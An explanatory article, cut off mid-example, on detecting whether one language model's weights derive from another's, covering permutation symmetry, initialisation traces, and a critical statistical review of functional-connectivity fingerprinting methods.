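# Identifying model lineage and stolen weights from internal activation structure

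## What it means for one model to be derived from another

An AI model's lineage is its ancestry, meaning the earlier model, if any, that its developers started from. Lineage matters because most of the cost of a large language model goes into producing its weights, and anyone who has these numbers can copy them, train them a little further and release the result under a new name. Some developers publish their weights under a licence that permits this on conditions, while others keep them secret, so any copy held by someone else was leaked or stolen.

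Questions about a model's origin have already come up. *SoK* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), a survey of methods for tracing language models, cites a report that a Stanford student group plagiarised the open model MiniCPM. Miqu-70B leaked from the French company Mistral in 2024, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) later confirmed from the weights that Miqu-70B descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

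As a language model reads text, its internal units take on values. The patterns among those values are one proposed source of evidence about lineage, because they may reveal whose weights the model is running on. Judging this evidence requires knowing what units and weights are, and what counts as deriving one model from another.

### One short text passing through a model

The experiments in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a small model size with 12 layers and 768 numbers for each position in the text. In an example model of this size, the vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text "The cat sat on the" becomes five tokens, and a lookup table turns each one into a list of 768 numbers.

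The first layer changes these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each position takes in a weighted mixture of the numbers at its own and earlier positions, so the list for "sat" now depends on "cat". In the second step, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by one table to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second table to get back to 768. Eleven more layers repeat both steps, each with its own tables. A final table converts the last position's list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, such as "mat", and the scores give the probability that each token comes next.

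The entries in all these tables are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the model reads. The values the model computes from a text are activations, and they change with the text. Each coordinate of an internal list is a hidden unit, or neuron. Each token has 768 activations at the end of every layer, so five tokens have 3,840, not counting the longer lists inside the MLPs.

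### Why hidden units can change places

The order in which an MLP's hidden units are listed doesn't affect its output. For example, an MLP might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with input values 3 and 1. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and 2, so its value is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Unit B has incoming weights 1 and −1, so its value is 3 − 1 = 2. The nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, so it leaves both values unchanged. The outgoing weights are 4 for A and 10 for B, so the output is 4×5 + 10×2 = 40, whichever unit is listed first.

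If we store B first and A second, and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the output is 10×2 + 4×5, which is still 40. The two versions agree on every other input too, but their stored weights differ. The first row was (1, 2) and is now (1, −1).

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a general form for reordering an MLP's units without changing its output. The MLP is written as W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ holds the outgoing weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. For any reordering P of the units, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because σ treats every entry alike and the two reorderings cancel. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways that all behave identically, and real layers have thousands of units. Other transformations also preserve the output. The same survey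 shows that in attention, an invertible change to one weight matrix can be cancelled by a matching change to another.

Someone who has copied a model can shuffle its units without reducing its quality, and a position-by-position comparison will then miss the copy. But if matching units appear in the same order in two models, the models probably have a common origin, because that order is arbitrary.

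### What random initialisation leaves behind

Before a model has seen any text, the software sets its weights to random values, using a number called a seed. Any ordering of the units would work equally well, so these random values largely determine which unit ends up in which role. Training then moves each weight in small steps from its starting value. Later training continues from there, and nothing in the usual procedure makes units trade places. The 500th unit in a layer of a fine-tuned model therefore normally corresponds to the 500th unit in its ancestor, while the 500th unit in a model with its own random start has no particular reason to match either.

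Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, examined how far later training moves a model's weights by measuring the cosine between the weights of released models. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and close to 0 when two long lists are unrelated. Seven base models and their instruction-following versions scored 0.99 or more. Specialist models for mathematics and code, whose developers had trained them on far more data, scored between 0.20 and 0.60 against their bases, a large shift but still well above zero.

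The random seed used to initialise a model can leave a subtler trace. Li and colleagues fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model and recorded its top prediction for each. The most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as expected by chance, and which token it was depended on the seed. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, it was always one token with seed 42 and another with seed 43.

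Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such leanings outlast training in *SeedPrints*. They trained four models from different seeds on the same text in the same order. The correlation between a trained model's leanings and those of its own untrained state was tiny, about 0.006, but still higher than for unrelated models. Their statistical test matched each trained model to its own starting weights and to none of the others it was compared with. It also identified a descendant after further training on code, which is very different from the web pages in the original corpus.

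The signal weakens with further training. For CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, the test of Tong and colleagues gave a probability of about 0.002 that unrelated models would correspond so well, not far below their cutoff of 0.01. This seems to reflect the test's limits more than a loss of evidence in the weights. Zhu and colleagues, who match hidden units directly, tested Llemma, a Llama 2 descendant with 750 billion tokens of extra training, and got a probability too small for the computer to represent.

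Results from image networks suggest some caution about which traces of the starting weights to expect, because ordinary training can erase the effect of their scale. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this scale and measured the trained network's accuracy. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, accuracy differed by as much as 26.5 percentage points between scales. The gap shrank to 4.3 points with Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, and vanished with a well-tuned standard recipe. The experiment did not address whether a trained network can be traced to its particular random draw, which lineage methods rely on.

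### The relations an examiner must keep apart

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) defines a parent model as one that serves as the starting point for another, the child. The simplest way to make a child is fine-tuning, which trains the parent's weights further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A variant that uses less compute freezes most of the weights and trains a small add-on. Continued pretraining, which was used to make CodeLlama, also trains the parent's weights further but on much more text, and there is no sharp boundary between it and fine-tuning.

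Other methods change the model's shape. In pruning, the developer removes layers or units and retrains what remains. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to get starting weights for its smaller Llama 3.2 models, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which layer of the large model each layer of the small ones came from. In layer expansion, the developer repeats copied layers or inserts new ones among them, then trains the deeper model. A model can also contain only some of another model's layers, as with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose design differs from Mistral-7B's but which combines some of Mistral-7B's layers with layers from elsewhere.

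Merging combines the weights of several parents, often by averaging. The parents normally need to share an ancestor already because, as the two-unit example suggests, averaging units that do not correspond would damage both models. A merged model has more than one parent, so lineage does not always form a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent and assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the collection, but an investigator cannot count on either condition.

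Two models may also share weights when neither was derived from the other. For example, Vicuna-7B v1.5 and CodeLlama-7B are both descendants of Llama 2. A comparison should find that they are related, but this would not show that one team had copied the other.

A shared name is little evidence that one model derives from another. The original Llama-7B and Llama 2-7B have the same developer and nearly the same design, but they were trained from separate random initializations, and Zhu and colleagues' tests found no connection between them. Official documentation can also be misleading. Altaf compared a fine-tuned release of the open model OLMo 2 1B with the main published version of its base and got a cosine similarity of 0.00. The fine-tuned model appears to have started from a checkpoint in a separate branch of the same repository, with which it scored 0.995.

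Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student can end up behaving much like the teacher, but the process copies no weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if the student had its own random initialization. They do the same for two models trained on identical data. This is a narrow, technical sense of "independent" that concerns only the weights. A distilled student still learned from its teacher, and a licence may well restrict distillation.

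In practice, developers mix the two. The *Ministral 3* (2026) report describes models that began as pruned copies of Mistral Small 3.1 and then learned from a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but its training started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the comparison in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) still shows that weight lineage almost undiminished. Calling the model "distilled" describes its relation to R1 but leaves out its relation to Qwen. The benchmark of Shao and colleagues lists the 14-billion-weight model from the same series under the Qwen2.5-14B lineage with the type "distillation", which is correct as long as the reader knows that the teacher was R1, not Qwen2.5-14B.

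| Relation of the suspect model to the reference model | Copied weights? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Yes, though training may have changed them a great deal |
| Pruning | Yes, a part |
| Merging | Yes, blended with those of other parents |
| Layer expansion | Yes, with repeated or new layers added |
| Two descendants of a common ancestor | Both have the ancestor's; neither copied the other |
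| Same family, separate random starts | No |
| Distillation | No, unless the student also started from the teacher's weights |
| Independence | No |

The reference model is the one whose owner alleges copying, and the suspect model is the one whose origin is in doubt. A derived model is one whose training started from some or all of another model's weights. Shao and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the model to inherit "a substantial portion" of the learned parameters. The two definitions classify cases such as StripedHyena differently, and for these an examiner would do better to report which layers match than to give a yes or no.

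### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

A fingerprint is a property a model already has that can identify it or its descendants. A watermark is a mark the developer deliberately adds before release, for instance by training the model to give a set reply to a secret phrase. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one paper calls the secret-phrase technique "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". Activation patterns are fingerprints in the sense used here. Their great practical advantage is that they need no preparation by the developer, whereas a watermark cannot protect a model that is already in circulation. However, they provide only probabilistic evidence, without the assurance that a secret key can give.

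Methods also differ in how much access the examiner needs. White-box access means having the model's weights and internal activations, while black-box access means sending queries and reading the replies, as any customer of an online service can. Liu and colleagues also describe a grey area between the two, where the examiner sees limited internal information.

Activations exist in the memory of the machine that runs the model, while a commercial service returns only text, sometimes with a few probabilities. To measure activations, an examiner normally needs the suspect model's weights or the cooperation of someone who has them. If the model is openly published, anyone can download the weights. But if a thief is running a stolen model behind a paid service, the examiner would need the cooperation of the party accused of stealing it.

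Outputs alone are a poor way to tell whether one model is derived from another. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-word probabilities diverged from those of Llama 2-7B. CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2-7B, diverged more than the original Llama-7B and Amber did, though both are independent of Llama 2-7B.

### Similar and derived

An examiner with the necessary access weighs two hypotheses. The first is that the suspect model's training started from some or all of the reference model's weights. The second is that the two models started from separate random weights, and any similarities come from similar data, similar design or distillation. A formal test usually takes the second as its null hypothesis. Two models descended from a common ancestor fit neither hypothesis, so rejecting the null doesn't establish which model was derived from the other, or whether both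 were derived from a third.

Similarity between two models does not establish that one was derived from the other, because independent models can also be very similar. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares unrelated models using centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs internally. REEF, an established fingerprinting method, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, but every unrelated pair in the comparison scored above 0.5. Versions of the same models with random, untrained weights averaged only 0.46, so training produced much of the similarity, plausibly because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by their outputs, accordingly presents similarity as a way to generate hypotheses about lineage for closer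 study.

A test result is evidence of derivation to the extent that it occurs more often among derived models than among independent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of derived pairs and 80 per cent of independent pairs exceed some similarity score. Exceeding that score is then almost no evidence of derivation, even if the score is high. Agreement in the order of thousands of interchangeable units is much stronger evidence, because training on the same data would not lead two separately initialised models to order their units alike. A failure to agree does not establish independence, however, because someone who copies a model can scramble the order.

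## Comparing correlations between neurons in two models

Shuffling a copied model's hidden neurons changes their order, but neurons that were active on the same words still are. An examiner might therefore recognise a copy by which neurons are active together, without knowing the position of any of them. Two research groups have built methods on this idea. Both start from functional connectivity, a concept borrowed from brain imaging, which here means the pattern of correlations between the activations of a model's neurons as it processes text.

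### The correlation matrix

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the model reads four tokens. Neuron 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, one for each token. Neuron 2 takes 2, 4, 6 and 8, and neuron 3 takes 1, −1, −1 and 1. The Pearson correlation between two neurons is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

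For neurons 1 and 2, we subtract each neuron's mean, which gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−3, −1, 1, 3). We then multiply the two lists token by token and add the products, which gives 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 10. The squared values add up to 5 for the first list and 20 for the second. We therefore divide by √5 × √20, which is also 10, so the correlation is 1. Neuron 3 already has a mean of zero. Its products with neuron 1 are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 0, so their correlation is 0. The correlation between neurons 3 and 2 is also 0.

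In general, if hᵢₖ is the activation of neuron i at token k, and h̄ᵢ is that neuron's mean over the text, the correlation between neurons i and j is

aᵢⱼ = Σₖ (hᵢₖ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼₖ − h̄ⱼ) / √[ Σₖ (hᵢₖ − h̄ᵢ)² × Σₖ (hⱼₖ − h̄ⱼ)² ]

The functional connectivity matrix holds this number for every pair of neurons. In the example it is:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
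| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we list neuron 3 first, the rows and columns move, but one pair of neurons still has a correlation of 1 and two pairs still have a correlation of 0. Multiplying all of neuron 2's values by ten doesn't change the correlations either. Blending neurons does change them. If we replace neurons 1 and 3 with their sum and their difference, the correlation between the two goes from 0 to 0.11. The correlations between neurons therefore stay the same when we reorder or rescale the neurons, but not under every rewriting of a model.

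A layer of the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 neurons, so its correlation matrix has 589,824 entries. The matrix for a layer of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model has about 26 million. The entries depend on the text as well as the model, and a very short text makes them unreliable, since over four tokens two unrelated neurons will often correlate strongly by chance.

Brain researchers compute the same kind of matrix from scans, with brain regions in place of neurons and moments of the scan in place of tokens. Preti, Van De Ville and Amico (2025) review work in which researchers scan each person on two days and match every second-day matrix to the most similar first-day matrix. In the study that started this line of research, researchers identified people from a pool of more than 100 with over 90 per cent accuracy when they were resting, and between 54 and 87 per cent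 when they were doing tasks. The margin between a person's similarity to their own earlier scan and their similarity to other people's tends to shrink as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone similar.

Identifying a model's lineage is harder than identifying a person in the brain studies, for two reasons. First, brain atlases give every person the same list of regions, so the correlation between regions 5 and 9 refers to the same two places in everyone's brain. Separately trained models have no such shared list. Second, the right person is always in the pool in the brain studies. A suspect model's true ancestor may be missing from the pool, in which case even a very close match would be wrong.

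### Matching graphs with trained encoders

The first method makes up for the missing atlas by training a program to find a correspondence between the two models. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about whether functional connectivity reveals how well a model predicts a text. An appendix to the January 2026 version covers detecting what the paper calls genetic relationships between models.

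They treat each correlation matrix as a graph, with neurons as points and correlations as links. To reduce computation, they keep only the strongest fifth of the links. For each of the two models, they train an encoder, a small neural network that turns a graph into a short list of numbers. The encoder learns a list of numbers for each neuron, combines each neuron's list with those of the neurons linked to it, and then takes the average and the maximum over all neurons.

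Both language models process the same batch of texts, so each text produces one graph in model A and one in model B. The encoders turn these graphs into vectors, and the dot product of two vectors gives their similarity score. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders together so that the two graphs of the same text score high and graphs of different texts score low.

Zheng and colleagues then test the encoders on new texts with a measure called GAUC. For each text, they take its graph in model A and rank all of model B's graphs by similarity to it. The text's score is the share of wrong graphs that rank below the right one. With five texts, for example, there are four wrong graphs, and if three of them rank below the right one, the score is 0.75. GAUC is the average score over all texts and both directions, multiplied by 100 here. Guessing would give 50. With 2,000 test texts, even a GAUC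 of 92 would leave about 160 wrong graphs ahead of the right one on average.

| Comparison | Models | GAUC |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | GPT-2 | 98.64 |
| | Pythia-160M | 96.92 |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.24 |
| Generations of one family | Qwen2.5 and Qwen1.5 | 96.10 |
| | Qwen2 and Qwen1.5 | 94.21 |
| | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2 | 93.27 |
| Different random seeds | Pythia-160M, three pairs | 93.59 to 94.20 |
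| Different families | GPT-2 and Pythia-160M | 92.00 |
| | GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 | 91.11 |
| | Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5 | 87.39 |

Successive generations of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, score 4.4 points higher on average than models from different families. Zheng and colleagues take this to confirm that the method detects genetic closeness. But the lowest score within the Qwen family is only 1.3 points above the highest score between families, and the table includes no pair in which one model is known to derive from the other.

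The rows for different seeds, which are the most informative control in the experiment, come from an earlier version of the paper and are missing from the later table. These Pythia models share a design and a training corpus but not their random starting weights, so they count as independent, yet all three pairs score higher than Qwen2.5 against Qwen2. In the earlier version, Zheng and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their scores, that different models converge on similar patterns of connectivity. The two readings are compatible, since all models could be similar and related ones slightly more so. For an examiner, the high scores of independent models are a bigger problem than the difference between the readings.

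These high scores are less surprising given that GAUC rewards encoders for telling texts apart in both models, which they can do by picking up facts about the text. The correlation matrix evidently contains such facts. From the matrix alone, Zheng and colleagues could estimate how well a model had predicted a given text, and for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B their estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.95. They could also tell which of ten academic subjects a question came from. Qwen2.5's average matrices for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another, but below 0.95 with the matrix for law. If two unrelated models both respond differently to a hard legal text and an easy one on physics, a pair of encoders can learn to match those responses, and the resulting correspondence is due as much to the encoders as to the models.

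*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia-160M without this training and found them quite different. Li and colleagues fed both models the same sample of 100,000 tokens and correlated the 144 attention heads within each model, which are the parallel units that carry out the attention step. In both models, heads in the same layer were strongly correlated, as expected of units that read the same input, but the correlation matrices otherwise looked very different. For example, the agreement between these correlations and the strength of the connections between heads, as calculated from the weights, was about 0.20 in GPT-2's middle and late layers. In Pythia it was 0.40 in the early layers and slightly negative in the late ones. The same two models can therefore look similar or very different, depending on whether the comparison includes a trained correspondence.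 Li and colleagues suggest that such differences could serve as a fingerprint, but they tested no pair in which one model was derived from the other, and GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training text, tokenizer and optimiser as well as in random initialisation.

Cruder descriptions of the network are unlikely to help. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built networks of features that are active together in two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Both networks had hubs, tightly linked communities and short connecting paths, at similar values, and neuroscientists find the same properties in the cortex. If these properties are common to language models and brains, finding them in two models is no evidence that one was copied from the other.

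Zheng and colleagues also ran what they describe as a fingerprinting test. They compared Pythia-160M after 127,000 steps of training with versions from 1,000 to 16,000 steps later. The difference in the weights grew from 1.57 to 8.74 per cent, while GAUC stayed above 96 throughout. That is about as high as Pythia-160M scores against itself (96.92), and 2 or 3 points higher than the models with different seeds score. The gap may well reflect lineage, but Zheng and colleagues report no margin of error, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen1.5 also reach 96.10.

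The test was also easy. Pythia's original training ended at step 143,000, exactly 16,000 steps after the starting point, so the "continued training" appears to be the last ninth of the model's pretraining, on the same kind of text. Someone who fine-tunes a stolen model would normally use different data.

Another comparison in the same appendix suggests that a change of data and purpose can matter a lot. LLaVA, an image and text model whose language part descends from Meta's Llama models, scored only 68.03 against LLaMA on image captions, well below every unrelated pair in the table above. The figures are not directly comparable, because captions are short and the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the links. Still, LLaVA scored 95.98 against itself in the same experiment, although there it was processing images as well as captions. An examiner who applied a single threshold to all these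 experiments would have missed LLaVA's descent from Llama and wrongly identified GPT-2 as related.

### The Functional Network Fingerprint

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) introduce the Functional Network Fingerprint (*FNF*), which uses no trained encoders. The method sorts each model's neurons into groups that tend to be active together, called functional networks, and then checks whether the activity of any group in one model rises and falls with that of a group in the other.

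1. Both models read the same ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At one chosen layer, the examiner records every neuron's activation at every token.
2. Independent component analysis (ICA) breaks each model's recordings down into 64 underlying patterns. ICA treats what it receives as a mixture of independent sources, and tries to unmix them. A standard example is recovering the voices of several speakers from microphones that each picked up all of them. Here, each source comes with a weight for every neuron.
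3. For each pattern, the examiner keeps only the neurons with the largest weights. These make up one functional network.
4. Averaging the activations of a network's neurons at each token gives the network's activity course, one number per token.
5. For each passage, the examiner correlates every course in the first model with every course in the second. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, which the examiner then averages over the ten passages.
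6. The FNF score is the largest of the 4,096 averages.

In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 2 would form a network, and its activity course would be 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. Step 5 uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values, not their size. If a network in the suspect model has the course 0, 1, 5 and 9, the score is 1, because both courses rise at every token. A course of 3, 1, 2 and 4 would score 0.4.

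The method doesn't need a shared map of the two models' neurons, because it tracks each neuron's activity across tokens and both models are given the same text. It also works when the models have different numbers of neurons. Reordering the neurons barely affects the scores, which stay above 0.99.

Liu and colleagues' clearest results are for Llama 2-7B. It scores 0.949 against its own chat version, which Meta made by fine-tuning it. The chat version scores 0.302 against Amber and 0.206 against OpenLLaMA, two models with the same architecture that other groups trained from scratch on other data. The table below adds their comparisons across families and two cases of layer expansion. The cross-model scores for Qwen use the instruction-following versions.

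| Models | Relation | FNF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-following version | Fine-tuning | 0.958 |
| Llama 2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuning | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | Layer expansion | 0.582 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Same family | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Same family | 0.575 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Layer expansion | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family | 0.537 |
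| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B | Different families | 0.377 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B | Different families | 0.322 |
| Llama 2-7B chat and Amber | Separately trained | 0.302 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and GLM4-9B | Same family | 0.290 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Different families | 0.256 |
| Llama 2-7B chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Separately trained | 0.206 |
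| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | Different families | 0.173 |

FNF gives models related by ordinary fine-tuning much higher scores than any pair from different families. It also does better than centered kernel alignment, which scores the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B at 0.86 but the related Mistral-7B and Solar at only 0.32. The pairs in the middle of the table are harder to classify.

### Where a cut-off of 0.5 leads

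Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong. Their verdicts follow this cut-off closely, although they say that the score is an indicator rather than a definitive criterion and that they also look for agreement across most of the passages. The cut-off comes from a common convention for describing correlations, so it isn't based on how high independent models tend to score.

Solar-10.7B is derived from Mistral-7B: its developers expanded Mistral's weights from 32 layers to 48 and trained the result. The two models score 0.574, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B score 0.575. Any cut-off that accepts the first pair also accepts the second, so the method works at this level only if Qwen2.5 inherited weights from Qwen1.5.

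Liu and colleagues describe the Qwen result as matching the models' "shared lineage", but they give no evidence that Qwen2.5's training started from Qwen1.5's weights. The score is a correct detection if it did, but a false match at the recommended cut-off if Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 from scratch. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would exclude the Qwen match, but it would also miss both expanded versions of Mistral-7B and some other known derivatives, such as the fine-tuned Vicuna at 0.596 and a heavily pruned Llama 2 at 0.501.

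Mistral-11B is a community release that Liu and colleagues describe as the same type of expansion as Solar. The two models score 0.796 against each other, much higher than either scores against Mistral-7B, their shared parent. This may be because their layers line up better with each other than with the parent's 32. The method's description refers only to "a specific Transformer block", and after an expansion it is not obvious which block in the child corresponds to which in the parent. An examiner could compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score, but this would also give independent models more chances to score high.

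### Family resemblance and derivation

Liu and colleagues set out to determine whether a suspect model derives from a reference model. In several of their experiments, however, the correct answer is that two models belong to the same family, and models in the same family need not share any weights. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of Qwen generations has the same weakness.

The scores for the GLM models may reflect similar architecture and training rather than inherited weights. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 score 0.580, while ChatGLM2 and GLM4 score 0.290, which is lower than the score for ChatGLM2 and Llama 3. Liu and colleagues explain that ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 have identical architectures and differ only in part of their training data, whereas GLM4 has a new architecture and new training methods. This explanation is reasonable, but it would work equally well if all three models had been trained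 from separate random starts. They also compare model families to species, each shaped by "architecture choices, tokenizer design, training data and optimization protocols", none of which involves copying weights. If these factors produce the resemblance, a developer who independently follows a similar recipe should expect a high score.

There is direct evidence that a model's design affects its functional connectivity. In Llama 3.1-8B, each group of four attention heads shares some weight tables, a common way to save memory. Li and colleagues found that correlation strength averaged 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in the same layer but different groups. Other models with this design would probably show similar blocks of correlated heads, whatever their origin.

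Other ways of comparing models have the same ambiguity. *TokenPrint* compares the words that two models' late internal states point towards. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than fine-tuned versions of a shared base, which scored 0.39. Correcting for shared vocabulary lowered these scores to 0.35 and 0.33. *Who Built This Model?* compares weights, and gives Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 an average score of 0.479, which is between its averages for independent models (0.311) and for models in the same series (0.650). The four Qwen pairs ranged from 0.310, about the average for independent models, to 0.588. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have different architectures and training data, so an intermediate score might reflect similar development practices, some reuse of weights, or both.

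A better test would use pairs of models whose history is known. Positive pairs could be documented derivatives and their base models. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, according to its technical report, as cited in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026). The most useful negative pairs would be similar models trained from separate random initializations, such as the original Llama-7B and Llama 2-7B. Pythia models with different seeds would be a harder test because they also share their training data. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison. They limit their claim to models trained independently "on distinct data or with different objectives", which excludes the independent models most likely to look like copies.

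Leaving the disputed families aside, Liu and colleagues compare only six pairs of unrelated models. All six score below 0.5, but six is too few to establish that false matches are rare. Even if 39 per cent of unrelated pairs scored above the cut-off, six pairs would all score below it about one time in twenty. Some of the pairs also share a model, so they provide somewhat less evidence than six independent pairs would.

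### The largest of 4,096 correlations

Taking the maximum correlation makes it harder to know what score to expect from unrelated models. One strongly correlated pair of networks out of 4,096 is enough to produce a high score, however weakly the other pairs correlate. The highest correlation also tends to rise with the number of networks compared. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3-8B using 10 networks per model, which gives only 100 correlations, the score was 0.197. It rose to 0.377 with 64 networks per model, then fell to 0.344 with 128.

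The number of networks also affects the result for the GLM pair. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 score 0.320 with 10 networks, 0.384 with 20, 0.620 with 40, 0.580 with 64 and 0.510 with 128. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 64 networks are enough. But the strictness of a fixed cut-off of 0.5 depends on the number of networks, and this pair would fall below it with 10 or 20.

If the neurons' activations were pure noise and each passage had 200 tokens, a single correlation would typically be about 0.07 in either direction, and an average over ten passages would be about 0.02. The largest of 4,096 such averages would be around 0.08, which is roughly the score that chance alone could produce. The unrelated models in the table score between 0.17 and 0.38, so something other than chance must be raising their scores.

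Part of the explanation may be that neighbouring tokens are not independent observations. If a neuron stays active for a whole sentence, a passage of 200 tokens contains far fewer than 200 independent readings, so chance agreement is more likely. Another likely cause is that unrelated models respond to the same things. Any language model has to handle commas, rare words and the start of a new sentence, and a small percentage of neurons in separately trained models do respond in nearly the same way. Taking the maximum over 4,096 candidates would select exactly these generic neurons, which are the least useful for telling one model from another.

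Testing on more text would help to separate the two explanations. If the score of 0.377 for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 came from chance, using 100 passages instead of ten should cut it to roughly a third, whereas if it came from a shared response to commas, it should stay about the same. Liu and colleagues did run 100 passages, but only for ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, where the score hardly changed (0.578 against 0.580). Chance therefore doesn't explain the agreement between those two models, but its cause remains open. The length of the passages also matters. Llama 2's chat version and Llemma, a known descendant of Llama 2, scored 0.872 on WikiText-2 but only 0.435 on a set of film-review snippets of around ten tokens each. On this evidence, an examiner who used short texts would miss a real derivative.

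The method lacks a null distribution, meaning the range of scores that independent models produce under the same procedure. This has to come from many real pairs of independent models, preferably including some with the same design and data. Scrambling the activity courses and recalculating the maximum would not supply it, because scrambling also destroys the responses that all models share, and so would make independent models look less alike than they are. Li and colleagues do something similar for attention heads, with 10,000 shuffles, which is a good way to check that correlations within a model are more than noise. If the examiner searches a large collection for a possible ancestor, the chance of a false match grows with every comparison. At a false match rate of 1 per cent, a search through 100 unrelated models would turn up at least one false match about 63 per cent of the time.

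Differences between tokenizers also complicate the comparison. Spearman's correlation requires two lists of equal length with matching positions, but one tokenizer may split a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 23. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they align the activity courses in such cases. If they match tokens by position, they would soon be comparing activity on different words, and the correlation would fall whatever the models' lineage. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and models from different families often do not, so this could account for part of the gap in the table between same-family and different-family pairs. Converting the activity courses to one value per word would remove the problem.

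A comparison in Liu and colleagues' appendix looks more promising than the headline score. They took the 64 groups of neurons that ICA had found in Llama 2's chat version, applied them to the same positions in the other model, and averaged all 64 correlations instead of searching for the best match. The scores for Amber and OpenLLaMA, which are independent of Llama 2, dropped to −0.001 and 0.005, while four models derived from Llama 2 scored between 0.32 and 0.89. The test is small, with only two independent models, but the gap is wide and the independent models scored close to zero, as expected for models with separate random starts.

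The positions of the networks also distinguish the derived models from the independent ones. Liu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons two networks share, divided by the number that belong to either. The highest overlap was 0.34 to 0.62 for the derived models and 0.07 to 0.11 for the independent ones. The two networks behind Amber's highest correlation with Llama 2, 0.302, had no neurons in common, which the correlation alone does not show. Both measures depend on the neurons keeping their places, however, so a copier could defeat them by reordering the neurons, unless the examiner first matched the neurons in one model to those in the other.

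## Comparing how two models represent the same inputs

Functional connectivity describes links between neurons, so an examiner still has to find some correspondence between the two models' neurons. Other methods avoid this by describing similarities between texts. For example, an examiner can run both models on the same 200 texts and check whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, however many neurons each model has.

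### From activations to a table of texts

Suppose we compare a layer of two neurons in model A with a layer of three neurons in model B. We give both models the same three texts and record the layers' activations at the last token of each text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Text 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Text 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

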